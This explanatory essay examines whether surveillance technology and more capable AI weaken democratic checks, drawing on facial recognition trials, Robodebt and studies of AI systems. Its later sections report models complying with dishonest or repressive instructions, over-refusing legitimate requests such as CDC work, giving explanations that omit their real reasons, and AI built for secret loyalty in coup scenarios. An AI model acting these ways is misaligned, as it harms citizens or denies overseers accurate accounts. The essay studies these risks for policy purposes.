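Officers first rejected an alert midway through the third of these London facial recognition trials, when the system matched a passer-by to a photograph of a much older woman. Commanders had told officers in briefings never to treat an alert as sufficient proof, but one also said the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded". In several cases, officers decided to stop someone because the similarity score was high. South Wales Police, which ran its own trials, trained operators to ignore the score and compare the faces.

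The working conditions also favoured stopping people. When London officers disagreed about an alert, they always settled it by trying to stop the person. Control room staff sometimes radioed a description to the street while they were still deciding, and each time officers tried to make a stop. In Leicester Square, the radio and tablet failed, so an officer ran after a man almost at once. The watchlist photograph showed moles that the man did not have, and his eyes were a different colour.

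In the later trials, officers on the street received alerts on handheld devices at the same moment as the control room. This was meant to add a second check, but the officers only ever overruled decisions not to stop someone, which they did often. In the last trial, they made the final decision in at least five cases and were wrong in three of them.

Human reviewers sometimes reject most of a system's alerts. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, South Wales Police's system issued 2,632 alerts, partly because many watchlist photographs were poor. Operators accepted 78 of them, or 3%. Fussey and colleagues also describe an operator there who lost confidence in the system after a run of bad alerts. People seem to adjust their trust to how accurate they find a system. This is sensible, but it creates a problem as systems improve. If 97 of every 100 alerts are right, an officer who accepts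 them all will rarely be wrong and will get little practice at spotting the other three.

These trials are now dated. They used a threshold of 0.55, whereas the London deployments of January 2026 used at least 0.64, and false alerts have become much rarer. Officers' handling of alerts may not have improved as much. In 2024, officers still threatened to arrest Shaun Thompson after the cameras confused him with his brother.

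### When a match leads to an arrest

Thompson went home after about half an hour. In the United States, several people have gone to jail because officers treated a match as an identification. One of them is Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested for cheque fraud after a false match. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and he is suing Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. In November 2026 federal judge S. Chad Meredith let the lawsuit continue, ruling that a match alone cannot justify an arrest.

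The Fourth Amendment requires probable cause for an arrest, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed a crime. A facial recognition match shows only that software found two faces similar, so police need other evidence connecting the person to the crime, such as phone records or a witness who knows them. According to Osorio's complaint, Kilmer's own department allows officers to use matches only as leads.

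According to ID Tech, Meredith also saw "good reason" to think that the court would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A warrant requires a second human review, by someone independent of the police, but that review fails if the first reviewer presents a computer's suggestion as an established fact.

Meredith refused to dismiss the case, but he has not found that Kilmer broke the law, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Meredith also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. Kilmer may be able to claim it again once both sides have presented evidence. The ruling also does not settle how much corroboration police need.

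That last question decided a similar case in Detroit. Police there put Porcha Woodruff's photograph in a line-up after a facial recognition search of petrol station video, and the victim of a carjacking picked her out. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025, finding that she had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). Her lawyer planned to appeal. The line-up gave the officer a second piece of evidence, which Osorio says Kilmer did not have. But it was weaker evidence than it looked, because the software picks out people who resemble the person in the video, and a witness who saw the real offender may well choose the same lookalike. Courts that accept this as corroboration will let many mistaken arrests through.

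Lawsuits can at least make officers answer for a careless review. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* quotes a complaint by Killinger, whom Nevada police arrested after a false match. According to the complaint, the officer testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened, because a match needed corroboration and he had none. He apparently knew what the check required, at least by the time he testified, but had not carried it out.

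### The Dutch tax lawyer's memo

Insiders have often understood a system's faults years before the public did. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, examined the Eindhoven childcare case in March 2017. In a memo to her superiors, she concluded that the authority had acted reprehensibly towards the parents and should compensate them. The national ombudsman recommended compensation five months later.

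Her superiors did not take the advice, and the authority went on defending its treatment of the parents. Palmen later told the parliamentary inquiry that she had been shut out of the matter. The memo became public only in the autumn of 2020, three and a half years after she wrote it. By then the Council of State had already changed its position on repayments, so the memo did not end the practice, but it was evidence that the authority's own lawyer had clearly warned it while families were still in debt. In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating them.

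### The warnings about Robodebt

Australian officials received more warnings, from more sources, and the scheme continued for longer despite them. A legal warning is a weak restraint if the agency can keep asking for advice until it gets an answer it can use. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had doubted the legality of averaging before it began, but in January 2017, while the press was reporting false debts and the ombudsman was investigating, the department obtained new internal advice that averaging could be acceptable as a last resort.

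In August 2018, an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, gave the department draft advice that the law did not support averaging as a way to establish debts. Officials never asked for a final version, and the government kept using the method for another fifteen months. Leaving the advice as a draft made it easier to treat the method's legality as unsettled.

Staff who handled the cases could see the errors without a legal opinion. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the Department of Human Services in early 2017 to explain how the scheme was producing false debts. Senior officials responded but did not change the method. She left the department that year and later told the Royal Commission that she had felt the department was stealing from the people it served. Another worker went to a journalist, which informed the public but did not stop the scheme either.

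These warnings mattered mainly after the scheme ended, when the Royal Commission could use them to show what officials knew and when. This made it much harder to excuse Robodebt as an honest mistake. The legal opinion that changed the policy came from the Solicitor-General, whom the government consulted only after recipients had sued.

### Why refusal rarely stopped a system

An official's refusal is powerful when the executive needs that person's cooperation. The IRS commissioner who ignored Richard Nixon's list of opponents in 1972 controlled the audits that the White House wanted. In April 2025 Melanie Krause, the acting IRS commissioner, decided to leave after the Treasury agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with immigration officials, and the agency supplied the addresses without her. Resigning can alert the public, but it also removes someone who might have obstructed the next request.

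Palmen and Taylor had even less leverage. They could describe the problem, but their superiors could keep the system running without their agreement. By contrast, the official who ended Amsterdam's Smart Check was in charge of the pilot and had promised to judge it by its results.

The record probably understates how well officials prevent abuses, because there is usually no scandal or inquiry when a lawyer persuades a department to drop an unlawful plan or a caseworker corrects a false debt. Even so, officials did not reliably stop the abuses that became public. Reviewers in London caught at most about half of the wrong alerts, and warnings in Australia and the Netherlands went unheeded for years. Officials were better at noticing problems and leaving written proof that courts, journalists and parliaments could use later. If software took over more of their work, losing people who document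 problems might matter more than losing people willing to refuse an order.

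## Whether surveillance technology causes backsliding

Histories of single systems cannot show whether surveillance technology makes a democracy more likely to decline, because they leave out the places that bought the same tools and came to no harm. Comparisons between countries include those places, but if countries with more surveillance also have weaker democracies, there are three possible explanations. Surveillance may weaken democracy, for example by deterring protest. Governments that are already weakening democracy may buy surveillance to protect themselves. Or something else may cause both, as when a wave of protest frightens a government into buying cameras and harassing the opposition.

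The explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different policies. If surveillance technology causes backsliding, restricting its sale would help protect democracy. If fear of unrest causes both the purchases and the crackdown, a government that could not buy cameras might use informers or soldiers instead.

### Protest and police purchases in China

The most detailed evidence that surveillance AI can suppress protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with about 28,000 contracts between facial recognition companies and public security agencies, mostly local police. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had hardly increased beforehand,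 so the agencies were probably reacting to the unrest.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases then reduced protest. Police buy more software where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the software look like a cause of unrest. To avoid this problem, the researchers used the weather, which police cannot control. When there were protests elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affected whether people in an area joined in. The researchers estimated how much unrest a given type of weather would normally produce, then checked whether the same weather produced less in areas that had already bought more facial recognition.

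A one-standard-deviation increase in facial recognition reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter, for example from eight extra incidents to six. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. The reduction was larger where agencies had also bought high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no detectable difference. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect either, which makes it less likely that the result just reflects modern or well-run local government.

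Although the weather was effectively random, purchases of facial recognition were not, and areas that bought more may also have tightened control in ways the researchers did not measure. The counts of unrest come from news reports in a country that censors its press. Some of the effect may have come from fear of the software rather than its performance. Olvera cites the researcher Steven Feldstein, who found that security agencies often overstate the power of their systems.

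China had no competitive elections, so the study could not measure democratic backsliding. It supports one step in the argument that surveillance weakens democracy, since protest is one way people restrain a government. But it also found that unrest leads to purchases of surveillance technology, which is reason to doubt simple comparisons between countries.

### Imports and the quality of elections

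Chinese companies that won a public security contract in an area with recent unrest became about three times as likely to start exporting. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) examined who buys such exports. They found 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021, mostly from company announcements and news reports, and analysed the 100 largest economies. They counted a country as a mature democracy if it scored at least 7 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10.

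| | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 48 | 52 |
| Average surveillance AI deals per country | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| Average deals with Chinese exporters | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Average deals with American exporters | 2.4 | 0.8 |

In absolute numbers, mature democracies made more than twice as many surveillance AI deals per country as weak democracies and autocracies. Weak democracies and autocracies were more likely to import surveillance AI only after adjusting for differences such as wealth and comparing it with other advanced technology. Summaries of the study often omit these conditions.

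Weak democracies and autocracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of high unrest, but not in the years just before or after. Mature democracies showed no such pattern. Among 46 weak democracies and autocracies, those that had imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest saw larger declines in election quality between the mid-2000s and around 2020, based on measures such as harassment of the opposition, media bias and violence. Imports from the United States showed a similar but less certain pattern. Among 45 mature democracies, there was no clear decline.

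Beraja and colleagues suggest that the imports and the declines may be "joint outcomes" of a government's move towards tighter political control, and they do not conclude that the imports caused the declines. Purchases of Chinese weapons also rose during unrest, which fits this explanation. In another version of the analysis, elections got worse in the two years after the imports. That makes it less likely that the decline always came first, but a government planning a crackdown might well buy the cameras beforehand.

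The researchers also found that, among weak democracies and autocracies, only 1 of the 21 countries with above-median imports during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the other 23. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in nine.

The result for mature democracies is reassuring but imprecise. The researchers ran the comparison five times with different adjustments. In one version, the margin of error included a decline as large as the one in weak democracies, but the version with the most adjustments makes a decline that large unlikely. The data omit domestic sales, such as Flock's cameras in the United States. The study also measured only elections, so it could miss the intimidation of protesters or journalists.

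It is also unclear why mature democracies fared better. Their courts and newspapers may have prevented abuse, or their governments may have wanted the technology only for ordinary policing. Either protection could disappear if the courts lost their independence or a different government took office.

Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a study which found that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance. This figure indicates the size of the market but doesn't measure the technology's effect on democracy.

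### Similar tools in democracies and autocracies

Sania and colleagues looked for mechanisms that national statistics leave out. They compared six systems, four of them run by countries they classify as democracies: Flock's cameras, British facial recognition vans, Amsterdam's Smart Check, and Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. The other two, run by autocracies, are China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines data on residents of Xinjiang, and Sfera, a facial recognition payment system in the Moscow metro.

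The researchers followed each system through ten stages: the original idea, public justification, procurement, design, links with other systems, testing, launch, oversight, safeguards and current state. They looked for features that made any of six authoritarian practices easier.

| Practice | Systems in democracies | Systems in autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Greater power to coerce people | Flock, British vans, Lavender | IJOP, Sfera |
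| Weaker accountability | Flock, British vans, Lavender | Sfera |
| Safeguards that exist mainly on paper | Flock, Lavender | None |
| Control of information, including invasive monitoring | None | IJOP, Sfera |
| Repression before people act | None | IJOP, Sfera |
| Exclusion of particular groups | Smart Check, Lavender | IJOP |

Features such as linked databases and weak rules appeared under both democratic and authoritarian governments, so a tool is not necessarily safe because a democracy uses it. But the two practices most directly useful against political opponents appeared only in the Chinese and Russian systems, as Bernard (2026) also noted in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*. In 2022, Moscow police used Sfera to detain 141 people over protests. They also arrested past protesters before major holidays, when no protest had begun.

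The classifications involve a lot of judgement. Police searches of Flock's network in connection with protests could arguably count as invasive monitoring. IJOP's absence from the row on accountability does not mean that police in Xinjiang are accountable. Lavender is a poor guide to backsliding because it is a wartime system used on people who do not vote in Israeli elections.

Six systems are too few to show how common these features are, and the researchers chose them partly because enough information was available in English. They also postponed studying features that might prevent authoritarian outcomes, so Smart Check appears in the table because of its bias, although Amsterdam tested for that bias, published the results and ended the pilot. Governments can use similar tools very differently, and this study did not measure how much courts, auditors or elections changed the outcome.

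### Whether prediction has a built-in limit

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI cannot give a ruler complete control, however good it becomes. Software that predicts who will oppose the government needs a threshold, just as facial recognition does. A low threshold produces many false alarms for the security services to handle and may anger the loyal citizens it flags, while a high one lets real opponents escape. They give the example of a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would catch about ten of them but wrongly flag about 10,000 other people, because real threats are so rare.

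They give three reasons why better AI would not solve this. Opponents will always be rare in the population. People change their behaviour once they know what the software looks for, by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. And local officials distort the data to please their superiors.

One example is the "health code" that Chinese authorities used during the pandemic, which could confine people to their homes by turning red. Some people received red codes by mistake, and anger at the restrictions contributed to nationwide protests in November 2022. The government relaxed the rules the next month. In the best-known abuse of the system, officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red to stop bank depositors from travelling to a protest. This was not a prediction error, because the officials already knew whom they wanted to stop.

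The argument is right that some trade-off will remain, but better models could make it much less costly. Suppose a million people include 1,000 opposition organisers:

| Model | Threshold | Organisers missed | Loyal people wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Low | 100 | 50,000 |
| Weaker | High | 600 | 2,000 |
| Better | Low | 10 | 1,000 |
| Better | High | 100 | 50 |

With either model, the government must choose between catching more organisers and wrongly flagging fewer people, but with the better one it can catch 90% of the organisers while wrongly flagging 50 people instead of 50,000. Anastasopoulos and Lian hold accuracy at 99% in their example, which leaves out most of this improvement.

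Prediction can improve only so far, because people hide their opinions and often do not know in advance whether they will join a protest. But many forms of repression do not require prediction. The paper accepts that AI can be effective at identifying known people, and enforcing Hungary's law required only establishing who had attended a banned march. A movement that avoids phones and public posts to evade surveillance will also find it harder to recruit strangers.

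A government might also escape the dilemma by punishing everyone the software flags and accepting the mistakes. Suppose it punishes a share *c* of its opponents and a share *f* of loyal citizens, and each penalty costs the person *P*. Joining the opposition then raises a person's expected penalty by

*P*(*c* − *f*)

In the 99% example, *c* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.01, so the deterrent is 98% as strong as it would be with perfect software, even though about 999 of every 1,000 people punished are innocent. Software can therefore be wrong about almost everyone it flags and still give people a strong reason to stay loyal, provided they know roughly the odds of being punished. The deterrent disappears only if the government punishes loyal people at nearly the same rate as opponents.

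Automation makes this strategy more practical because sending 10,000 fines takes little work. The remaining obstacle is the anger of people wrongly punished, which may not be enough to stop a government. Australia's governing coalition won an election while Robodebt was sending out false debts on a far larger scale. Sania and colleagues report that in Xinjiang the authorities used simple rules rather than sophisticated predictions to decide whom to detain, and that inaccuracy did not prevent mass detention. Harsh penalties carry more risk, but a government willing to use violence may survive the backlash. Iran's cameras did not stop women from defying the dress code or prevent the mass protests of January 2026, which the government put down by killing large numbers of people.

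Anastasopoulos and Lian wrote about autocracies. In a democracy, wrongly flagged people have better ways to fight back, because they can sue, talk to reporters and vote. False positives should therefore do more harm to the government, but only while the courts, the press and elections work. If those institutions failed, the threshold problem would stop being a safeguard.

### What is known about established democracies

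None of these studies shows that surveillance technology caused an established democracy to decline. The main statistical evidence covers 45 mature democracies, counts only imports, measures only elections and ends around 2020. It therefore can't rule out harm, especially from domestic systems or tools adopted since.

The order of events in Hungary fits the explanation that weakening democracies adopt surveillance. V-Dem dates the country's decline from 2009, 16 years before parliament let police use facial recognition against people attending Pride. The American case is harder to interpret because Flock's camera network was already growing quickly by 2022, three years before the country's democracy score fell sharply. Nothing suggests that the cameras caused that fall, but they gave federal agents a ready-made way to track people once the government's priorities changed.

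Surveillance technology can make backsliding worse without starting it. The tools might do little political harm until a government wants to misuse them, so a comparison of national averages could fail to show the danger for years.

Local comparisons could provide better evidence. American towns have installed and removed Flock's cameras at different times, so researchers could compare changes in protest attendance in towns that installed them with changes in similar towns that had not yet done so. Towns may buy cameras because of protests, as police did in China, and researchers would need to account for this.

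## Would more capable AI erode the checks? The argument premise by premise

Studies of cameras and scoring tools cannot settle the effects of more capable AI, meaning systems that can read, reason, write and carry out long tasks on their own. The main reason to expect worse from such systems is that they could replace many of the people a government has always needed to help it abuse its power. Some of those people might object or talk.

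Three works from 2025 develop this idea. Tokson applies it to the police. An automated force needs fewer officers, so its commander needs the loyalty of fewer people. In the extreme case, one person who controlled the system could dominate an area without human allies. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers a sudden seizure of power. It argues that a leader could replace human helpers with AI systems built to be loyal to that leader, perhaps secretly, or could gain exclusive access to the most powerful systems. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a process that nobody needs to plan. It argues that institutions have served people partly because they could not run without people. Economies need workers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does that work, governments have less reason to keep people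 content.

Applied to policing and administration, this reasoning has five premises:

1. Past abuses came to light because many people had to carry them out or could see them.
2. More capable AI lets an executive act with fewer people, faster and on more targets.
3. AI systems will not refuse orders or report abuses as people might.
4. Overseers will gain less from AI than the agencies they oversee.
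5. Some government will exploit this before the checks adapt.

An argument can be weak even if each of its premises is plausible. If each of the five premises were 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true would be only about a third.

### Whether abuses came to light because many people were involved

Suppose an abuse requires 500 officials, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. If software reduces the staff to 5, the chance falls to about 5%.

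Real officials do not act independently. People in one agency share managers, legal advice and the fear of losing their jobs, so they often stay silent together. Suppose that in 70% of agencies the staff are too frightened for anyone to report anything, while in the other 30% each official has a 3.3% chance of doing so. The average official still has a 1% chance, but the result is very different:

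| Officials involved | Chance of a report if officials act independently | Chance if staffs tend to stay silent together |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 30% |
| 100 | 63% | 29% |
| 5 | 5% | 5% |

The second column fits the record better, since officials in Australia and the Netherlands mostly warned their superiors and went no further. It also suggests that large staffs have protected the public less than the simple calculation implies. AI would therefore have less protection to remove, though a fall from 30% to 5% is still a large loss.

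The premise also covers people who could see an abuse without taking part in it, and they have mattered more. In nine of the ten finished cases compared earlier, people outside the agency first exposed the problem publicly. Automation does not remove these witnesses and may create more. If a system sends false debt notices to 10,000 people, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of interesting a lawyer or reporter, at least one of them will almost certainly succeed, however few officials run the system.

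That calculation fails for secret measures, such as searches of protesters' faces, so exposing them depends much more on insiders. Reporters also rely on insiders to confirm what outsiders suspect, as they did when reporting on ICE's lists of observers. The premise is therefore strongest for covert surveillance and weakest for decisions that people receive by post.

### Whether AI lets an executive act with fewer people

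Reading is the clearest case. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to read one person's social media posts. Checking a million people would take 500,000 hours, or about 300 analysts working for a year. If software reads everything and passes 1% of the accounts to analysts, about three analysts could check those accounts in a year.

Known government uses of language models are more modest than this:

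- **Immigration.** British asylum officials have tried a tool that summarises interviews. In a 2025 evaluation, the Home Office found that it saved about 23 minutes a case, but that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. In the United States, ICE uses a Palantir tool to summarise and sort tips from the public.
- **Policing.** Some American forces use Draft One, a product of the company Axon, which writes a first draft of a police report from body-camera audio.
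- **Benefits.** Britain's welfare department has used AI to read claimants' letters and pick out people who may need urgent help.

In each of these uses, an official still makes the decision. There is little public evidence that police, benefits or immigration agencies let AI agents investigate people and issue penalties on their own. But few governments keep a public register of the software they use, so the lack of evidence is only weak reassurance.

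Anastasopoulos and Lian raise a good objection about errors. A ruler who lets software act alone gains speed and coverage, but even a small error rate then produces thousands of wrongful penalties. Having officials check each alert avoids many of those errors, but alerts queue up and much of the speed is lost. In the example above, three analysts could keep up only because the software passed on 1% of the accounts. If it passed on 10%, the work would need about 30 analysts.

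More capable AI should ease this bottleneck, because a system that can read a whole file can also dismiss many of the false alarms. The remaining errors may not deter a government willing to accept them, as the earlier discussion of thresholds showed.

Physical force is harder to automate. Tokson reports that New York has bought robot dogs that can open doors, and that the city and about a dozen other American police departments use the same 400-pound patrol robot. These machines mostly film and patrol. An agency still needs people to arrest someone, guard a detention centre or carry out an eviction.

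But many state penalties require no force. A government can issue a fine, stop a benefit, cancel a visa or remove a name from the voter roll by changing a database, and Robodebt imposed penalties of this kind on a huge scale with simple software. More capable AI could also choose targets by reading what they have written and give each one a plausible individual reason for the penalty. Tokson warns that pervasive surveillance could produce grounds to arrest almost anyone for a minor offense such as jaywalking, which would make selective enforcement much easier.

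The premise holds for watching, selecting and penalising people on paper. It is much less secure for anything that requires officers on the street.

### Whether AI systems would refuse orders or report abuses

In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Staff and members barricaded the doors. An opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed, and he backed away. Tokson uses the episode to argue that automated forces would remove a restraint, because a machine feels no shame and will follow its commander's orders. He adds that full automation can eliminate whistleblowing.

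The best experimental evidence on this point concerns petty cheating. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the basic task, people watched die rolls privately and earned one cent for reporting a one, up to six cents for a six, so they could earn more by lying.

For one pair of experiments, 390 people wrote instructions for someone else to do the reporting. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 other people, who earned a bonus for following them, and to language models. Nearly all the people and models obeyed honest instructions. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* gives the rates for fully dishonest ones, including those from a similar experiment on tax evasion:

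| Task | People who complied | GPT-4's compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income for tax | 26% | 61% |

Three other models complied with dishonest die-roll instructions between 79% and 98% of the time. The gap between people and AI models matters more when a scheme needs several steps in turn. If five people each had an independent 42% chance of complying, all five would comply about 1% of the time, compared with about 70% for AI models with a 93% chance at each step. But a minister can replace an official who refuses, so people are a weaker barrier than in this calculation.

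Köbis and colleagues also tested warnings, and the most effective was a specific ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. It reduced cheating but usually did not eliminate it, and newer models responded less to warnings than GPT-4 did. A government that ran its own system would decide whether to include such a warning.

Other experiments in the series suggest that AI changes the behaviour of the person giving the orders. When people reported the die rolls themselves, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they had to write exact rules for a machine, and only about 15% when they could set a dial between accuracy and profit. A minister who would not tell staff to invent debts might still give a system a savings target and avoid asking how the system met it.

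These results do not transfer directly to government. The sums were a few cents, the participants were not officials with careers to protect, and the models are now old. Cheating on a die roll is a much smaller wrong than persecuting a journalist, so people and models might refuse more often when the stakes are higher.

#### Tests with repressive requests

*The Dictatorship Eval* (Hall, March 2026) was a more direct test. It gave five leading models 138 tasks based on authoritarian methods, such as building a surveillance system or spreading disinformation. When asked directly, Claude and ChatGPT resisted every request and Gemini resisted most. Grok complied with half, and DeepSeek with nearly 80%.

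The differences almost vanished when Hall asked for routine programming changes to software plainly written for repression. All five models complied with nearly all of these requests. One fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose, and another added record-keeping to a system designed to give a company's critics worse answers.

Other AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human judgement. Developers have also released newer models since. The weakness he found still matters because officials rarely describe their projects as repression. A large task split into small technical steps may never contain a request that looks worth refusing. Human staff face the same problem, though a programmer who spends months on a system has more chances to work out its purpose.

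Hall also gives the case against refusal. A request to improve "citizen engagement scoring" could serve repression or ordinary administration, and a model may not have the context to tell which. Wrong refusals can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic, which makes Claude, helped fix the problem.

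Refusal does not always protect citizens, either. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that language models routinely decline to help people get around rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. A newsletter post about the work, Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* (2026), mentions a follow-up that used authoritarian actions like those in Hall's tests. The models were again too deferential when users asked for help evading those actions. If these results hold for newer systems, AI may help a government impose an unjust rule and decline to help people get around it.

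The premise that AI will not refuse is too strong, because some models do refuse open requests for repression, perhaps more reliably than frightened staff would. But developers decide what a model refuses, and a government can choose a different model, disguise the request or have the restrictions removed. The lack of reporting is a bigger gap, since even a model that refuses does not normally tell a court or newspaper about the order. Giving it the power to do so would create other risks, such as false accusations and leaks of private data.

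### AI that follows the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws and refuse orders to break them. They consider this especially important for agents that work for governments. Because an AI agent cannot be prosecuted or dismissed, its design has to provide some of the restraint that fear of punishment gives officials.

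The proposal would help most against abuses that break a clear rule. An agent told to issue Robodebt debts based on averaged income might have refused in the first case, or at least asked for a payslip.

Requiring AI agents to obey the law would help less against backsliding through legal change. An executive that controls parliament can pass the law it needs and then order the agent to follow it. Hungary's ban on Pride was valid under a domestic statute and probably conflicted with European law, so an agent asked to identify marchers would have had to decide which law to obey. Whoever trains the agent would strongly influence that decision. Davidson and colleagues support rules of this kind, but the rules protect people only if someone independent can verify that the deployed system still follows them.

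### Suppliers' limits on government use

A company can also restrict what a government does with its product. The best-documented attempt led to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how, in autumn 2025, the department told the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for the domestic surveillance AI makes possible.

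On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

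The government had a serious argument, since voters elect a president, not Anthropic, to direct the armed forces. Hegseth said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

Courts have ruled both ways. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair process. The judge said the department could choose a different supplier but could not punish the company for its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the government in a separate case about a parallel designation under another law. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that the company might alter Claude to stop it performing security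 tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The department can therefore keep Claude out of its systems for now. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that one of the department's senior officials had insisted on the designation even after a judge ruled against it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, since it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case.

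The dispute shows how little a company could enforce through a contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its limits and could not directly see how the department used Claude. The government version included a monitor that gave each request a risk score, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores, so the company might never have known if officials had broken the terms.

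A single company's limits also cover only its own products. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and a government can run models that anyone can download without any supplier's permission. The punishment may make other companies less willing to object. A law against mass domestic surveillance would bind every supplier and the government itself, so it would be a much stronger limit than terms of service. It would also settle the objection that a private company was making public policy.

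### Whether overseers will gain less from AI

Agencies start with advantages over the people who oversee them: they hold the data, choose the software and control access to both. Sania and colleagues found that centralised systems under executive control, particularly in security and military institutions, often face no formal oversight. Where many organisations share a system, each can pass responsibility to another.

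But much of oversight consists of reading, and language models make reading much faster. The Australian officials who said they could not read 13,000 tribunal decisions a year could now use software to find the few in which the tribunal called a whole scheme unlawful. An auditor could compare every search of a number plate network with the case file that supposedly justified it. A small newspaper could search thousands of disclosed emails, and a law office could look for the same error in hundreds of clients' letters. Claimants could also get help writing appeals, which very few people filed against Robodebt.

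Overseers who use AI need to check its work. Courts in several countries have sanctioned lawyers for filing AI-written arguments that cited nonexistent cases. A false accusation that an agency targeted journalists could similarly do years of damage to the newspaper or auditor that made it, so overseers may have to verify their results more carefully than an agency that can tolerate mistakes.

The effect of faster decisions depends on the kind of abuse. Suppose AI lets an agency make 100 times as many decisions, while auditors can check ten times as many files at random:

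| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Files checked at random | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions found if 2% are wrong | 20 | 200 |
| Chance of finding at least one of 50 political targets | 40% | 5% |

The auditors get better at measuring widespread error, which depends mainly on how many files they check, but worse at finding the few people whom officials targeted for their politics. To find this kind of abuse, which is the most relevant to backsliding, auditors would need software that could examine all 10 million decisions, and an agency would have to give them complete records.

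#### Complete logs

AI agents could create such records by logging each instruction they received, each file they opened, and each draft and decision they made. This would be better evidence than investigators usually get, since officials often give instructions by telephone or in meetings. For example, the log would include an order from a minister's adviser to look for tax problems among opposition donors.

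An agency can also design software to leave less evidence. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation reported that Axon's Draft One did not keep the original version of a police report, so nobody could tell which words the software had written. California has since passed a law requiring police to keep the first draft.

A log is useful only if the agency cannot edit it and someone independent can read it. The risk scores in the government version of Claude would fail the second condition if only the department could see them. A court or auditor could hold a copy. But a complete record of searches about people is another sensitive database, and an executive that gained control of it could learn whom the auditors were investigating.

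#### Explanations that may not be the real reasons

A language model can give a fluent explanation of a decision that has little to do with how the model reached it. Anthropic's researchers tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and identifying cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. These models are old, but the result is a reason not to treat a system's explanation as evidence of why it flagged someone.

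Auditors can check a system without relying on its explanations by testing pairs of cases that differ in one detail. Suppose they submit 1,000 invented benefit claims twice, changing only whether the claimant belongs to an opposition party. If the system flags 20 claims when the claimants aren't members and 60 when they are, the auditors have found a problem, whatever reasons the system gives.

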